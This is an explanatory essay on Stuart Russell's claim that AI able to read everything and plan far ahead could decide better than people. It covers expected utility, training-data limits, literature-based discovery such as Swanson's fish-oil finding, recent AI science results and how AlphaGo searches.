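# Could AI that has read everything decide better than people, and end war, disease and poverty?

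## The argument and where it comes from

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to build machines able to perceive, reason, learn and act. Some leading AI researchers expect such machines to eventually make better decisions than people in most areas, including medicine and government. A few eminent scientists have also suggested that this level of intelligence could end war, disease and poverty. People often make these two claims together, though each needs different evidence.

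Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, made the first claim in an April 2017 TED talk, *3 principles for creating safer AI* (Russell, 2017). He began with the board game Go, at which a computer program had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's greatest players, the year before. He said that the real world is much bigger, more complicated and less visible than a Go board, but that acting in it is still a decision problem. Machines could not yet read, "at least with understanding", but he was sure that they would, and that very soon afterwards they would have read everything people have ever written. If they could also look further ahead than people can, as they already did in Go, and had access to more information, he argued, they would be able to "make better decisions in the real world than we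 can".

A machine that merely stores and searches the world's libraries does not meet Russell's description, because it must understand what it reads. The machine Russell describes also needs information from beyond the library. In *If We Succeed*, an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Russell (2022) gave the example of satellite images that would let computers pick out every object on Earth of fifty centimetres or more, every day, weather permitting.

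### What counts as a better decision

"Better" has a technical meaning here. AI researchers call anything that perceives and acts an agent. Russell's examples of agents range from thermostats to nations. An agent's objective is whatever its actions aim to bring about. Since the field began, researchers have defined an agent as intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives.

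Few actions have certain results, so the definition needs probabilities. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell compares two bets. Bet A gives a 20 percent chance of winning $10, and bet B gives a 5 percent chance of winning $100. On average, bet A is worth 0.20 × $10 = $2 and bet B is worth 0.05 × $100 = $5, so a gambler who faces this choice repeatedly ends up richer by taking B.

Money is a poor measure of value when the sums are large. Russell's next example is a choice between a certain $10,000,000 and a 1 percent chance of $1,000,000,100. The gamble is worth a dollar more on average, but hardly anyone would take it. In the eighteenth century, the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli addressed this problem by replacing money with utility, meaning how much an outcome is worth to the person who gets it. Russell's graduate students told him they would need about a 50 percent chance of a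 billion dollars to give up a sure ten million. If winning nothing has a utility of 0 and ten million dollars has a utility of 1, their answer gives a billion a utility of 2, even though it is 100 times as much money. The 1 percent gamble then has an expected utility of about 0.01 × 2 = 0.02, compared with 1 for the sure ten million.

This quantity is expected utility: the value of each possible outcome of an action, weighted by its probability and summed.

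EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

The better decision is the action with the highest total. In the mid-twentieth century, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences obey a few consistency rules, such as preferring A to C if they prefer A to B and B to C, will choose as if maximising such a total. An agent can choose rationally without doing any arithmetic, as a cyclist with no brakes does when steering for the slower of two possible crashes.

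The formula shows how each part of Russell's argument affects a decision. Reading and extra information should improve the probabilities. Looking further ahead lets the machine compare more possible actions and more of their distant consequences. Neither supplies the utilities, U, which someone has to get right separately. If the utilities are wrong, a machine with excellent probabilities will be very effective at pursuing the wrong outcomes.

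Russell also thinks that people's decisions leave plenty of room for improvement. In *Human Compatible*, he notes that people have preferences about their own future lives and those of their grandchildren, yet they cannot find the right moves on a chessboard, which is tiny and has well-defined rules.

### The four premises

Taken apart, the whole case from reading to the end of poverty has four steps.

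1. The reading premise: a machine can take in, and use, everything people have written.
2. The planning premise: a machine can look further ahead than people can.
3. The decision premise: wider reading, longer planning and more information together give better real-world decisions than people make.
4. The upside premise: civilisation is a product of intelligence, so much more intelligence could end war, disease and poverty.

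The argument in the TED passage also depends on an unstated condition, that the machine's objectives match ours. Most of Russell's talk is about this condition. In *If We Succeed* he remarked that AI research had so far aimed at systems that are "better at making decisions", and that these do not make better decisions if their objectives diverge from people's. Alignment is researchers' term for making an AI system pursue what people actually want. Russell hoped that reading would help machines with this too, since so much of what people write is about somebody doing something and somebody else getting upset about it.

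The strongest versions of the last two premises concern general-purpose AI, a system that can quickly learn to perform well at any task people can do. Many writers call this artificial general intelligence, or AGI. A superintelligence far exceeds the best people in nearly every kind of thinking. Russell rejected the idea, which both terms suggest, that machines move up a single scale of intelligence until they pass us. His examples were a search engine, which remembers very well but cannot plan, and a chess program, which plans very well but cannot remember. A machine could therefore satisfy one premise years before another, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the rest.

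### The promise and the warning

The premise that AI could bring such benefits is older than the TED talk. In *Human Compatible*, Russell traces his part in it to a lecture he gave to a mostly retired audience at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in London in November 2013. He offered them five candidates for the biggest event in the future of humanity: everyone dies, everyone lives forever, we learn to travel faster than light, a superior alien civilisation visits, or we invent superintelligent AI. He picked AI because it would help us avoid the catastrophes and, if physics allows, get the good things on the list. He added that it might also be the last event in human history.

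A few months later the film *Transcendence*, in which a dying AI researcher uploads his mind to a computer, gave him an occasion to say so in print. He wrote an article with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, which the *Huffington Post* published on 19 April 2014. *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014), the better-known printing, appeared in the British newspaper *The Independent* on 1 May. They argued that everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence. Nobody can predict what people might achieve once AI magnifies that intelligence, they wrote, but "the eradication of war, disease, and poverty would be high on anyone's list".

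That is a statement about what people would want to do with more intelligence, not a forecast that they would succeed. The article doesn't explain how AI would end a war or feed anyone. The warning follows immediately and takes up far more of the text. Success would be the biggest event in human history, and it "might also be the last". The four named autonomous weapons as the near-term worry and economic dislocation as the next. Beyond those, they warned of machines that repeatedly improve their own design until nobody can control them, and they complained that few people outside a handful of non-profit institutes were doing serious research on the problem.

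The same reasoning reappeared several times over the next three years, usually without the claim about war. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, repeated the sentence about civilisation almost word for word and called the eradication of disease and poverty "not unfathomable". When Hawking opened a research centre in October 2016, he said that "surely we will aim" to eradicate both, which is again a statement of intent, according to the transcript in the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*. He also hoped to undo some of the damage that industrialisation had done to nature. In November 2017 he told a technology conference in Lisbon that effective AI could be the biggest event in the history of civilisation, "Or the worst. We just don't know" (Detrick, 2017, *Stephen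 Hawking Isn’t Sure Whether Artificial Intelligence Will End Poverty or Kill*).

Russell's TED version is the boldest of these. With access to a lot more intelligence, he told the audience, there is "really no limit to what the human race can do". That promise takes up about twenty seconds of a talk that runs more than seventeen minutes. He then turned to gorillas, whose prospects have suffered because their ancestors gave rise to a more intelligent species, and to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. He later put a money value on the poverty part of the promise. But nobody in these texts says the benefits will arrive by themselves once the machines are clever enough.

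### What has changed since 2017

Russell was referring to another speaker at the same conference, the Japanese AI researcher Noriko Arai, when he said that machines could not yet read. She had spent years building the Todai Robot, a system meant to pass the University of Tokyo's entrance exam. Arai explained in *Can a robot pass a university entrance exam?* that it worked by searching and optimising. For a question about the planet that shares its name with Mozart's last symphony, it searched for words such as "last" and "symphony" and ranked "Jupiter" first. Using methods like this, the robot reached the top 20 percent of candidates, which was good enough for more than 70 percent of Japan's universities but not for the University of Tokyo. Study International (2017) reported that Arai was alarmed that a machine that "could not read or understand" had beaten thousands of high-school students.

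Language models have since changed the situation. A language model is a neural network that engineers train to predict text. The network is in effect a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Software first cuts the text into tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. The network takes in a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

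Suppose a network has to predict the next word after "water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain because the air pressure there is". If it has learned only grammar, it will spread its probability over hundreds of adjectives. Training adjusts the network's numbers so that they also encode something about altitude, which makes "lower" more probable, although nobody types in the fact about mountains. Companies then usually train the model further to follow instructions, reason through problems and use tools such as search engines.

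In a 2020 interview with the Carnegie Council, Russell said that nobody yet knew how to make machines that could, among other things, make decisions over long timescales or build concepts on top of other concepts. In *If We Succeed*, two years later, he acknowledged that language systems processed thousands of times more text in a few days than any human has ever read, but he called their understanding of language brittle and "often parrot-like". He thought it too optimistic to suppose that more data and computing power would be enough. He expected the field to move back towards systems built on logic and probability theory, though he admitted that many of his colleagues disagreed.

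The swing has not come so far, and events have not followed the order he described at TED. He expected AI to understand text first and to read everything soon after. Instead, engineers trained networks on as much text as they could get, and whatever understanding the networks have came from that training.

Language models can now pass the University of Tokyo entrance exam, which defeated Arai's robot. In 2026 LifePrompt, a Tokyo AI company, gave that spring's papers to several models, and instructors from the education company Kawaijuku marked the answers. In the most competitive science stream, OpenAI's model scored 503 points out of 550 and Google's 496, while the best human candidate scored 453, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Models Take University of Tokyo Exam... Surpass Top Human Scores*. ChatGPT had failed the university's exams two years earlier, according to Kyodo News'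 *In Japan, ChatGPT tops 2 universities’ entrance exams*. On the national test that applicants sit first, ChatGPT's score rose from 66 percent in 2024 to 91 and then 97 percent, bne IntelliNews' *ChatGPT breezes through Japan’s university entrance exams* reports. Its weakest subject in 2026 was Japanese language, at 90 percent, according to Kyodo News' *ChatGPT earns perfect scores in 9 entrance exam subjects*.

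These results do not settle whether the models understand what they read. Arai argued in 2017 that a machine can earn good marks without understanding, and that still holds when the marks are higher. In a later podcast for ACM, a society for computing professionals, she said that her robot could now pass the Tokyo exam if it were combined with ChatGPT, but she worried about people who read too poorly to notice when ChatGPT is wrong. The reading premise requires only that a machine can take in and use what people have written, and by that standard the change since 2017 is very large. In 2022 Russell still listed search engines that answer questions from what they have read as a future development. They are now ordinary products, so parts of his argument can be tested.

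The objections roughly follow the premises. Critics of the reading premise point out that much of what people know is never written down and that the written record is lopsided. Russell himself told the TED audience that books mostly describe kings, princes and elite white men. Go has fixed rules and hides nothing from the players, so success at it may be weak evidence that a machine can plan in a world where rules change and information is hidden. Some events may also be impossible to predict, however far ahead a machine looks. The decision premise faces a statistical difficulty too, because some questions can't be answered by any amount of further data of the same kind. Critics of the upside premise argue that slow experiments, scarce materials or conflicting interests may hold back cures, incomes and peace more often than a shortage of thinking does. Finally, people disagree about whether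 engineers can meet the condition about objectives, and about whose objectives they should use.

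## What a machine gains by reading everything, and what text leaves out

The reading premise starts from a difference in quantity that nobody disputes. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, every day for 60 years, would get through about 2.6 billion words:

250 words × 60 minutes × 8 hours × 365 days × 60 years ≈ 2.6 billion words

At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 3.5 billion tokens. The Chinese company Alibaba says it trained Qwen3, a family of language models released in April 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, or roughly 10,000 of these reading lifetimes. In the same month, Meta reported about 40 trillion for one of its Llama 4 models, although that total includes images. These were among the largest training sets disclosed in 2025. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which make most of the strongest models of 2026, don't publish the size of theirs.

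### How much there is to read

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) at the research institute Epoch AI estimated in *Will we run out of data?* that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of public text good enough to train AI on. The 90 percent interval ran from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

The 300 trillion figure counts the same text more than once. In the paper behind it, Villalobos and colleagues started with the about 510 trillion tokens on the part of the web that search engines index. They judged that developers could use between 10 and 40 percent of web text after filtering. They then multiplied the result by up to five, because a network keeps learning when it trains on the same text repeatedly. For example, keeping a fifth of the text and counting it three times gives 510 × 0.2 × 3 ≈ 306 trillion. On these assumptions, there are about 50 to 200 trillion tokens of distinct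 usable text, and the largest training sets already contain a sizeable share of that. The researchers expected developers to use up the whole stock between 2026 and 2032.

A great deal of writing is missing from the text used to train AI. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the whole web, including pages that search engines don't reach, holds about 3,100 trillion tokens. Their estimate excludes private messages, which raise legal problems and sit on platforms owned by competing companies. Many journals are behind paywalls. Google's engineers counted about 130 million different books in 2010, and by 2019 the company had scanned some 40 million of them. Anthropic bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages, according to a June 2025 ruling by the American judge William Alsup. People speak about 7,000 languages, but English accounts for more than two fifths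 of the pages in Common Crawl, the free web archive that many developers start from.

No machine has read everything, and Russell's phrase was always an idealisation. But a machine that has read a tenth of the world's usable text has still read more than a person could in thousands of lifetimes. How much of that text it can use matters more than how much it has read.

### Storing, recalling and combining

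A trained network is too small to hold a full copy of its training text. Meta trained a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion adjustable numbers on about 15 trillion tokens, or 60 terabytes of text at four bytes per token. At two bytes per number, the finished network takes up 140 gigabytes, about 1/430 the size of the text. Ordinary compression software shrinks English text only to perhaps a quarter of its size, so the network must lose most of the wording. It tends to keep whatever recurs, such as grammar, well-known facts and common patterns of argument. It is much less reliable about things that appeared only once in the text.

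Nothing about the novel *The Shining* lets a reader work out that it came out in 1977, so a model either remembers the date or produces a plausible wrong one, which researchers call a hallucination. Developers reduce the problem by giving models search tools to look up the relevant document when the question arises.

Looking things up can be very valuable, but people sometimes mistake it for discovery. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager, Kevin Weil, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that tracks these problems, replied that "open" on his site only means he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. This was still useful to mathematicians,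 because authors in different fields often use different words for the same thing, which can make existing solutions hard to find.

The most interesting thing a machine could do after reading everything is combine facts that nobody has combined before. No one can read all of medicine, so two halves of a useful idea may be published in journals that have no readers in common.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

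Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, found such a pair in 1986. According to *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, he was a mathematician by background, not a physician, and he coined the phrase "undiscovered public knowledge" for what he was looking for.

Swanson started from Raynaud's syndrome, in which the small blood vessels of the fingers close up in the cold. *EpiphaNet*, a paper on a later search tool, describes his steps. Searching the articles on Raynaud's, he found a few reports that patients had unusually thick blood and stiff red blood cells. He then went through articles about those blood properties that did not mention Raynaud's in their titles, and learned that fish oil in the diet makes blood thinner and red cells more flexible. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* describes another link he found,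 through platelets, the cell fragments that make blood clot. They clump together too readily in Raynaud's patients, and a fatty acid in fish oil reduces the clumping. No article connected fish oil with Raynaud's, but he proposed that fish oil might treat it.

Three years later, DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah (1989) reported a test in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*. They gave 32 patients twelve capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil and cooled their hands in water. After six weeks, the median time before an attack among patients on fish oil had risen from about 31 minutes to about 47. Among patients whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease, the researchers could no longer provoke an attack in five of 11 on fish oil, compared with one of nine on olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not benefit.

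Researchers call Swanson's pattern the ABC model: if A affects B, and B is associated with C, then A may affect C. This conclusion is only a hypothesis, because it can be false even when both links are true. If thick blood accompanies Raynaud's without causing the attacks, thinning the blood won't reduce them. The two links may also hold for different people or at different doses.

There are also far too many such chains. Swanson's later paper, *Literature-based Resurrection of Neglected Medical Discoveries* (2011), counted 9,284 diseases and 32,726 substances in the standard index of medical terms, which makes over 300 million pairs to consider. For *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* (2004), Wren used a computer to link any two terms that appeared in the same record, across nearly 13 million medical records. Some terms were so common ("blood"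 was in 17.5 percent of the records) that almost everything was indirectly linked to almost everything else. When Wren ranked everything that shared links with Raynaud's, fish oil came 1,025th by one method and 1,512th by another. Swanson had not worked down a list like that, and Wren's list also included links that doctors already knew. But someone who did work down it would have had to test a thousand other ideas before reaching fish oil.

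*Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* repeated the search on records from before 1986 and found that at most 8 percent of the 1,852 linking terms were useful. It then improved the filtering by training a program to discard useless terms and allowing only certain kinds of term, which raised fish oil from 128th place to 45th under its better ranking rule.

Sometimes the missing idea is already in print and people have ignored it. In 1973 a German doctor named Vosgerau reported that magnesium injections had quickly ended migraine attacks in ten patients. Other researchers cited him twice in the next fifteen years. In 1988 Swanson described eleven indirect connections between magnesium and migraine, and mentioned Vosgerau's article and a few others. Over the following decade researchers cited three of those forgotten papers about 57 times, and all but two of the citing articles also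 cited Swanson. A machine that reads everything would presumably have found Vosgerau's report, but it would still have needed a reason to pick it out from the many small, uncontrolled reports that turned out to be wrong.

### What AI systems have found since

Language models have an advantage over Swanson's lists of shared words because they can take account of how a sentence relates two terms. Google's Co-Scientist, built on Gemini 2.0, uses this ability to propose experiments. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes it as a group of AI agents that generate, debate, rank and refine hypotheses. For acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, Co-Scientist suggested drugs and drug combinations that looked promising in cell lines. Nature Asia reported that they would still need rigorous preclinical and clinical testing.

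Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford University, compared Co-Scientist's choices with his own in a search for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. Co-Scientist chose three drugs and Peltz chose two that featured prominently in the fibrosis literature, according to Google DeepMind (2026), and he then tested all five on live human liver cells. His two showed no benefit. His team reported in *Advanced Science* that two of Co-Scientist's three reduced the scarring response. That is encouraging, but five drugs are very few. If exactly two of the five worked and chance decided which, there would be a 30% chance that both were among Co-Scientist's three. One specialist, Steven O'Reilly, also told *New Scientist* in 2025 that scientists already knew these drugs counteracted fibrosis. If he is right, Co-Scientist was doing something closer to recall than discovery.

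A closer match to Swanson's idea came from microbiology. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years studying stretches of DNA that move between bacteria and can carry genes for drug resistance. These elements build their own protein shells but lack the tails they need to get into a new cell. The team had discovered that the elements borrow tails from various viruses, but had not yet published the finding. When the researchers put the question to Co-Scientist, it ranked the same explanation first. Penadés later told *New Scientist* that all the pieces were already in print, in separate places, and that the system had put them together. The system therefore saved the step of combining them, but laboratory work had already established the answer.

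Scientists chose to publicise these successes, so we can't infer from them how often the approach works. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) noted that the hypotheses were mostly simple, of the form "this drug will work for that".

*GIANTS* (He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a more systematic test. The researchers collected about 17,000 cases in which a research paper had combined the ideas of two earlier ones. They gave language models summaries of the two earlier papers and asked for the main insight of the later one. Another model then scored each answer from 1 to 10 for similarity to the real insight. A small open model, Qwen3-4B, averaged 4.75, which on this scale means the right topic without the central contribution. Google's much larger Gemini 3 Pro did about as well. After training on this task, the small model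 beat Gemini 3 Pro by 34 percent. Practice at combining ideas therefore improved the skill much more than additional reading had.

The test has weaknesses. The later paper presents only one of the many good ideas that two papers could lead to, and a model wrote the reference answers. However, two human raters broadly agreed with the automatic scores on a sample of 60.

### Discoveries and errors from the same source

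Models have trouble recalling rare facts, but those facts may also help them discover things. In 2024 the computer scientists Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala used a statistical rule, the Good–Turing estimate, to explain hallucination. If a fifth of the items in a sample appear exactly once, then about a fifth of further draws will be items not yet in the sample. A model whose probabilities match its training data will therefore assign a similar share of probability to statements absent from that data. Kalai and Vempala assumed that nearly all such statements are false.

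Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, pointed out that every discovery is also a statement the model has never seen. They added a band of plausible candidates, which the evidence supports without settling. If γ is the average chance that the candidates a model produces from this band are true, then

discoveries ÷ plausible falsehoods = γ ÷ (1 − γ)

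At γ = 0.5 the model makes one discovery for every such falsehood, and at γ = 0.1 it makes one for every nine. We would expect the lower value in ambitious research, where most bold ideas fail.

The researchers then tested whether training on facts that appear only once helps models make discoveries. They gave two open models a set of chemical elements, some desired properties and a partial description of a crystal, and asked for the material's exact formula. They trained the models on a database as it stood in November 2024 and tested them on formulas that first appeared in a September 2025 snapshot. In some training sets every combination of elements appeared more than once, while in others up to 100 percent appeared only once. The models got more new formulas right when more combinations appeared only once, and the same happened when they had to predict an edit to a stretch of DNA. Letting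 a model reason for longer raised the scores, but the pattern remained. On materials from the 2024 database that the models had not seen, false answers rose along with correct ones.

The benefit of single facts disappeared when the models trained on the same material three or five times. This matters because developers who run short of new text will have to repeat old text, and Epoch AI's figure of 300 trillion tokens already counts such repetition. The models were small and narrowly trained, and it is not yet known whether the effect carries over to the largest ones.

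### The 722 manuscripts

Mathematics is the field best suited to a machine that learns from text, because a proof needs no laboratory and, in principle, everything it depends on is written down. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, covering 372 groups of results, that an unreleased model had largely produced. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, and an average result took the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major open question about how hard it is for computers to find even approximate solutions.

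About 42 percent of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). A Lean proof guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the problem as typed in, so a mathematician still has to confirm that this is the intended problem. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, and it revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told *Scientific American* that he expected most of the work to be right or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve.

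Even a correct proof may be of little use to people who can't follow it. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who looked up the manuscript on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that as a journal editor he would have thrown it away.

If most of the results hold up, hundreds of new theorems would be strong evidence that language models can combine written knowledge in new ways instead of only repeating it, at least where they can check their own reasoning.

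It is not always clear, though, what a machine had read before it made a discovery. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids. Two mathematicians who had been working on it, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that the company had gained access to their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied it. The same month Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that its model Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. According to *The New York Times*, a research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, the model started much closer to the discovery than the announcement suggested. Outsiders can't judge how close without a record of what the researchers told the model and when.

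### What text leaves out

Some of what decision-makers need to know is missing from the written record, and some of what the record contains is misleading. Russell conceded the bias towards kings and princes. A bias in medicine has more direct consequences. In 2008 the psychiatrist Erick Turner and his colleagues compared the published trials of 12 antidepressants with the full set that companies had registered with the American drug regulator. In the journals 94 percent of the trials appeared to have succeeded. The regulator's own reviews put the figure at 51 percent. A machine that had read every journal article would have been confidently wrong, and more articles of the same kind would have made it more confident. (Later copying adds plain slips too: Kastrin, Cestnik and Lavrač (2025), in *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Literature-Based Discovery*, tell Swanson's story with thick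 and thin blood the wrong way round.)

Wider reading can partly correct this, however. Turner found the discrepancy by comparing the regulator's files with the journals, and a machine can do this tedious cross-checking everywhere except for trials that left no record.

The philosopher and chemist Michael Polanyi raised a deeper objection in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), where he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Tacit knowledge is what people know how to do but cannot fully put into words. One of his examples was cycling. Riders stay upright by steering into each fall, along a curve that depends on their lean and the square of their speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and a beginner who reads it will still fall off. Scientists also depend on tacit knowledge. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories trying to copy a new kind of gas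 laser. None succeeded from the published articles alone, and those that did succeed had been in contact with people who already had a working laser.

But a machine may still be able to learn what people can't put into writing. Nobody can write down how to recognise a face, yet neural networks learned to do it from photographs. A machine with instruments could pick up laboratory skills by practising. King, who builds robot scientists, describes an early one called Adam that formed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose experiments to distinguish between them, ran the experiments with laboratory robots and used the results to revise its hypotheses. He still ranks human scientists above machines in what he calls "tacit experimental understanding". Practice is also limited by the speed of the equipment, so a machine can't learn these skills as fast as it reads.

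Breadth of reading may make up for some of the experience that language models lack. In Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter on forecasting, a forecaster who works with an AI company accepts that the models don't have the feel for events that people get from living. But he now thinks this matters less than he once believed. His reason is that people often rely on judgement because they don't have time for analysis. The company's system read election results in Amharic for one question and Vatican newsletters for another.

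Those documents existed, but the economist Friedrich Hayek was concerned with facts that are often never written down. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued against central planning on the grounds that an economy runs on "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". One of his examples is the shipper who earns a living by filling half-empty cargo ships. Such knowledge is scattered among millions of people, and much of it would be out of date by the time anyone could compile it. Prices let people respond to it without anyone gathering it in one place. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users use less of it, though few of them know why the price rose.

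Computers have weakened part of this argument. Ships now broadcast their positions, companies log their inventory by the minute, and a model with access to those records could find the empty space sooner than the shipper. Russell's satellites would add to those records. But the shipper still has no reason to share what he knows, because he profits from knowing something that others don't. Companies guard their records for the same reason, as Epoch AI's researchers recognised when they left private data out of their estimate of available data. People also discover some of what they know only when a price or an emergency forces them to choose, so there may be nothing to collect beforehand.

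Yann LeCun, who for many years led AI research at Meta, thinks text is simply too thin a source. In a podcast with Lex Fridman in March 2024 he compared a language model with a four-year-old. The model's 10 trillion tokens, at two bytes each, came to 2 × 10¹³ bytes. The child had been awake for about 16,000 hours, taking in some 20 megabytes a second through the eyes:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 20,000,000 bytes ≈ 10¹⁵ bytes

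On those figures, the child had taken in about 50 times as much data as the model. LeCun's later lectures use a tenth of that rate for the eyes and a larger training set for the model, which makes the two totals roughly equal, at about 10¹⁴ bytes each. The comparison therefore depends heavily on the data rate for the eyes, which nobody knows well. It also counts bytes rather than what anyone learns from them. One moment of vision looks much like the next, and people born blind reason perfectly well. LeCun replies that repetition is useful because it lets a learner work out how objects behave.

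His point is strongest for physical skills, and developers can respond by training on more than text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web's images are equivalent to 300 trillion tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion, together several times the usable text. But watching a video of someone stacking blocks doesn't provide the experience of handling them.

The psychologist Alison Gopnik emphasizes that difference. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), she and the political scientist Henry Farrell, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans argued that people misunderstand these systems when they treat them as minds. The paper compares the systems with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people draw on what others have learned. A library makes a society cleverer, but it has no desires and does not investigate anything.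 Children, by contrast, find things out by trying them. In an earlier study, Gopnik and two colleagues asked how to draw a circle without a compass, offering a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot and an irrelevant object. Children and adults usually saw that they could trace round the teapot, but the language models of the time chose it less often.

Those models are now several generations old, and OpenAI's manuscripts are difficult to describe as transmission alone. Gopnik and her co-authors could answer that Swanson also produced something new from a library, and that people still chose which questions mattered and which answers to trust. Much of the disagreement is about whether to call the system a mind, but a machine wouldn't have to be one to decide better by reading everything. The practical question is whether it can find out what nobody has written down. Adam could do this for a narrow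 set of questions about yeast. Co-Scientist depended on Peltz to test its suggestions in liver cells, and a drug that works in those cells still has to work in patients.

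## Planning further ahead than people can

A decision-maker who knows a great many facts still has to work out where each possible sequence of actions would lead before choosing one. Computer scientists call this lookahead. Russell's evidence that machines would do it better than people was AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol at Go. It "can think 60 or more moves into the future", he told getAbstract in *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*.

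### How AlphaGo looks ahead

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. A player has about 250 legal moves at each turn. The number of ways the next 50 moves could go is therefore

250⁵⁰ ≈ 10¹²⁰

Go has far more possible sequences of moves than the observable universe has atoms (about 10⁸⁰), so no computer could check them all. A player who considered only five moves a turn and stopped after ten turns would have 5¹⁰ sequences to check, or about ten million, which is easy for a computer. The difficulty is choosing the right five moves and knowing who is ahead when the search stops. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) explains how AlphaGo learned to do both.

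AlphaGo chose moves using a policy network, a neural network that gives every legal move a probability. The engineers trained it on 30 million positions from games between strong players on an internet Go server. It predicted the expert's next move 57 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for the best earlier system. The engineers then improved a copy by having it play against older versions of itself.

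AlphaGo judged positions with a value network, which estimates who will win from a given board. The engineers first tried training it on complete games between people. That failed because consecutive positions in a game differ by only one stone but share the same result, so the network memorised the results. They then had the program play 30 million games against itself and trained the network on one position from each.

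The search combines the two networks. Starting from the current board, it repeatedly follows a line of play, at each turn picking the move with the highest total of two numbers: the average value the search has found for that move so far, and a bonus proportional to

P ÷ (1 + N)

where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. Suppose the policy network gives one move a probability of 0.4 and another 0.1. After seven tries, the first move's bonus has dropped to 0.4 ÷ 8 = 0.05, while the untried move still has 0.1. The search will now try the second move unless the first has turned out clearly better. When a line reaches a new position, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of a very fast play-out to the end of the game, and uses the answer to update every move along the line. When time runs out,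 it plays the move it has tried most often.

Russell worked on the problem of deciding what to think about long before AlphaGo. On the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Stuart Russell* episode, he said that thinking is only useful if it might change the decision. If one move guarantees a draw and another certainly loses, there is no reason to study the losing move further. But a move that looks slightly worse than the draw and might win deserves more thought. A search that follows this rule is wide at first and then narrows to a few lines 40 to 60 moves long. People find such lines very hard to follow because they can't remember the sequence or picture the board that far ahead.

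AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none. In that match it examined thousands of times fewer positions than IBM's chess computer Deep Blue did against Garry Kasparov in 1997.

Much of AlphaGo's strength therefore comes from good judgement about positions rather than the depth of its search. Without any lookahead, the improved policy network still won 85 percent of games against Pachi, a program that played at a good amateur level. Russell says AlphaGo can play at a professional level when it looks only one move ahead. It acquired this judgement from tens of millions of games, each with a clear winner. A machine that plans in another field needs an equivalent source of experience.

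### What Go leaves out

AlphaGo has the rules of Go built in, so it can compute exactly what the board will look like after any sequence of moves. The whole board is visible to it, and its goal never changes. A finance minister considering a new tax has none of these advantages. Nobody knows the rules for how millions of taxpayers will respond, much of the economy is hidden from the ministry, and the government may want something different in a year. Russell makes the same point about chess and says that hidden information requires "qualitatively different algorithms", which keep track of what the machine can't observe.

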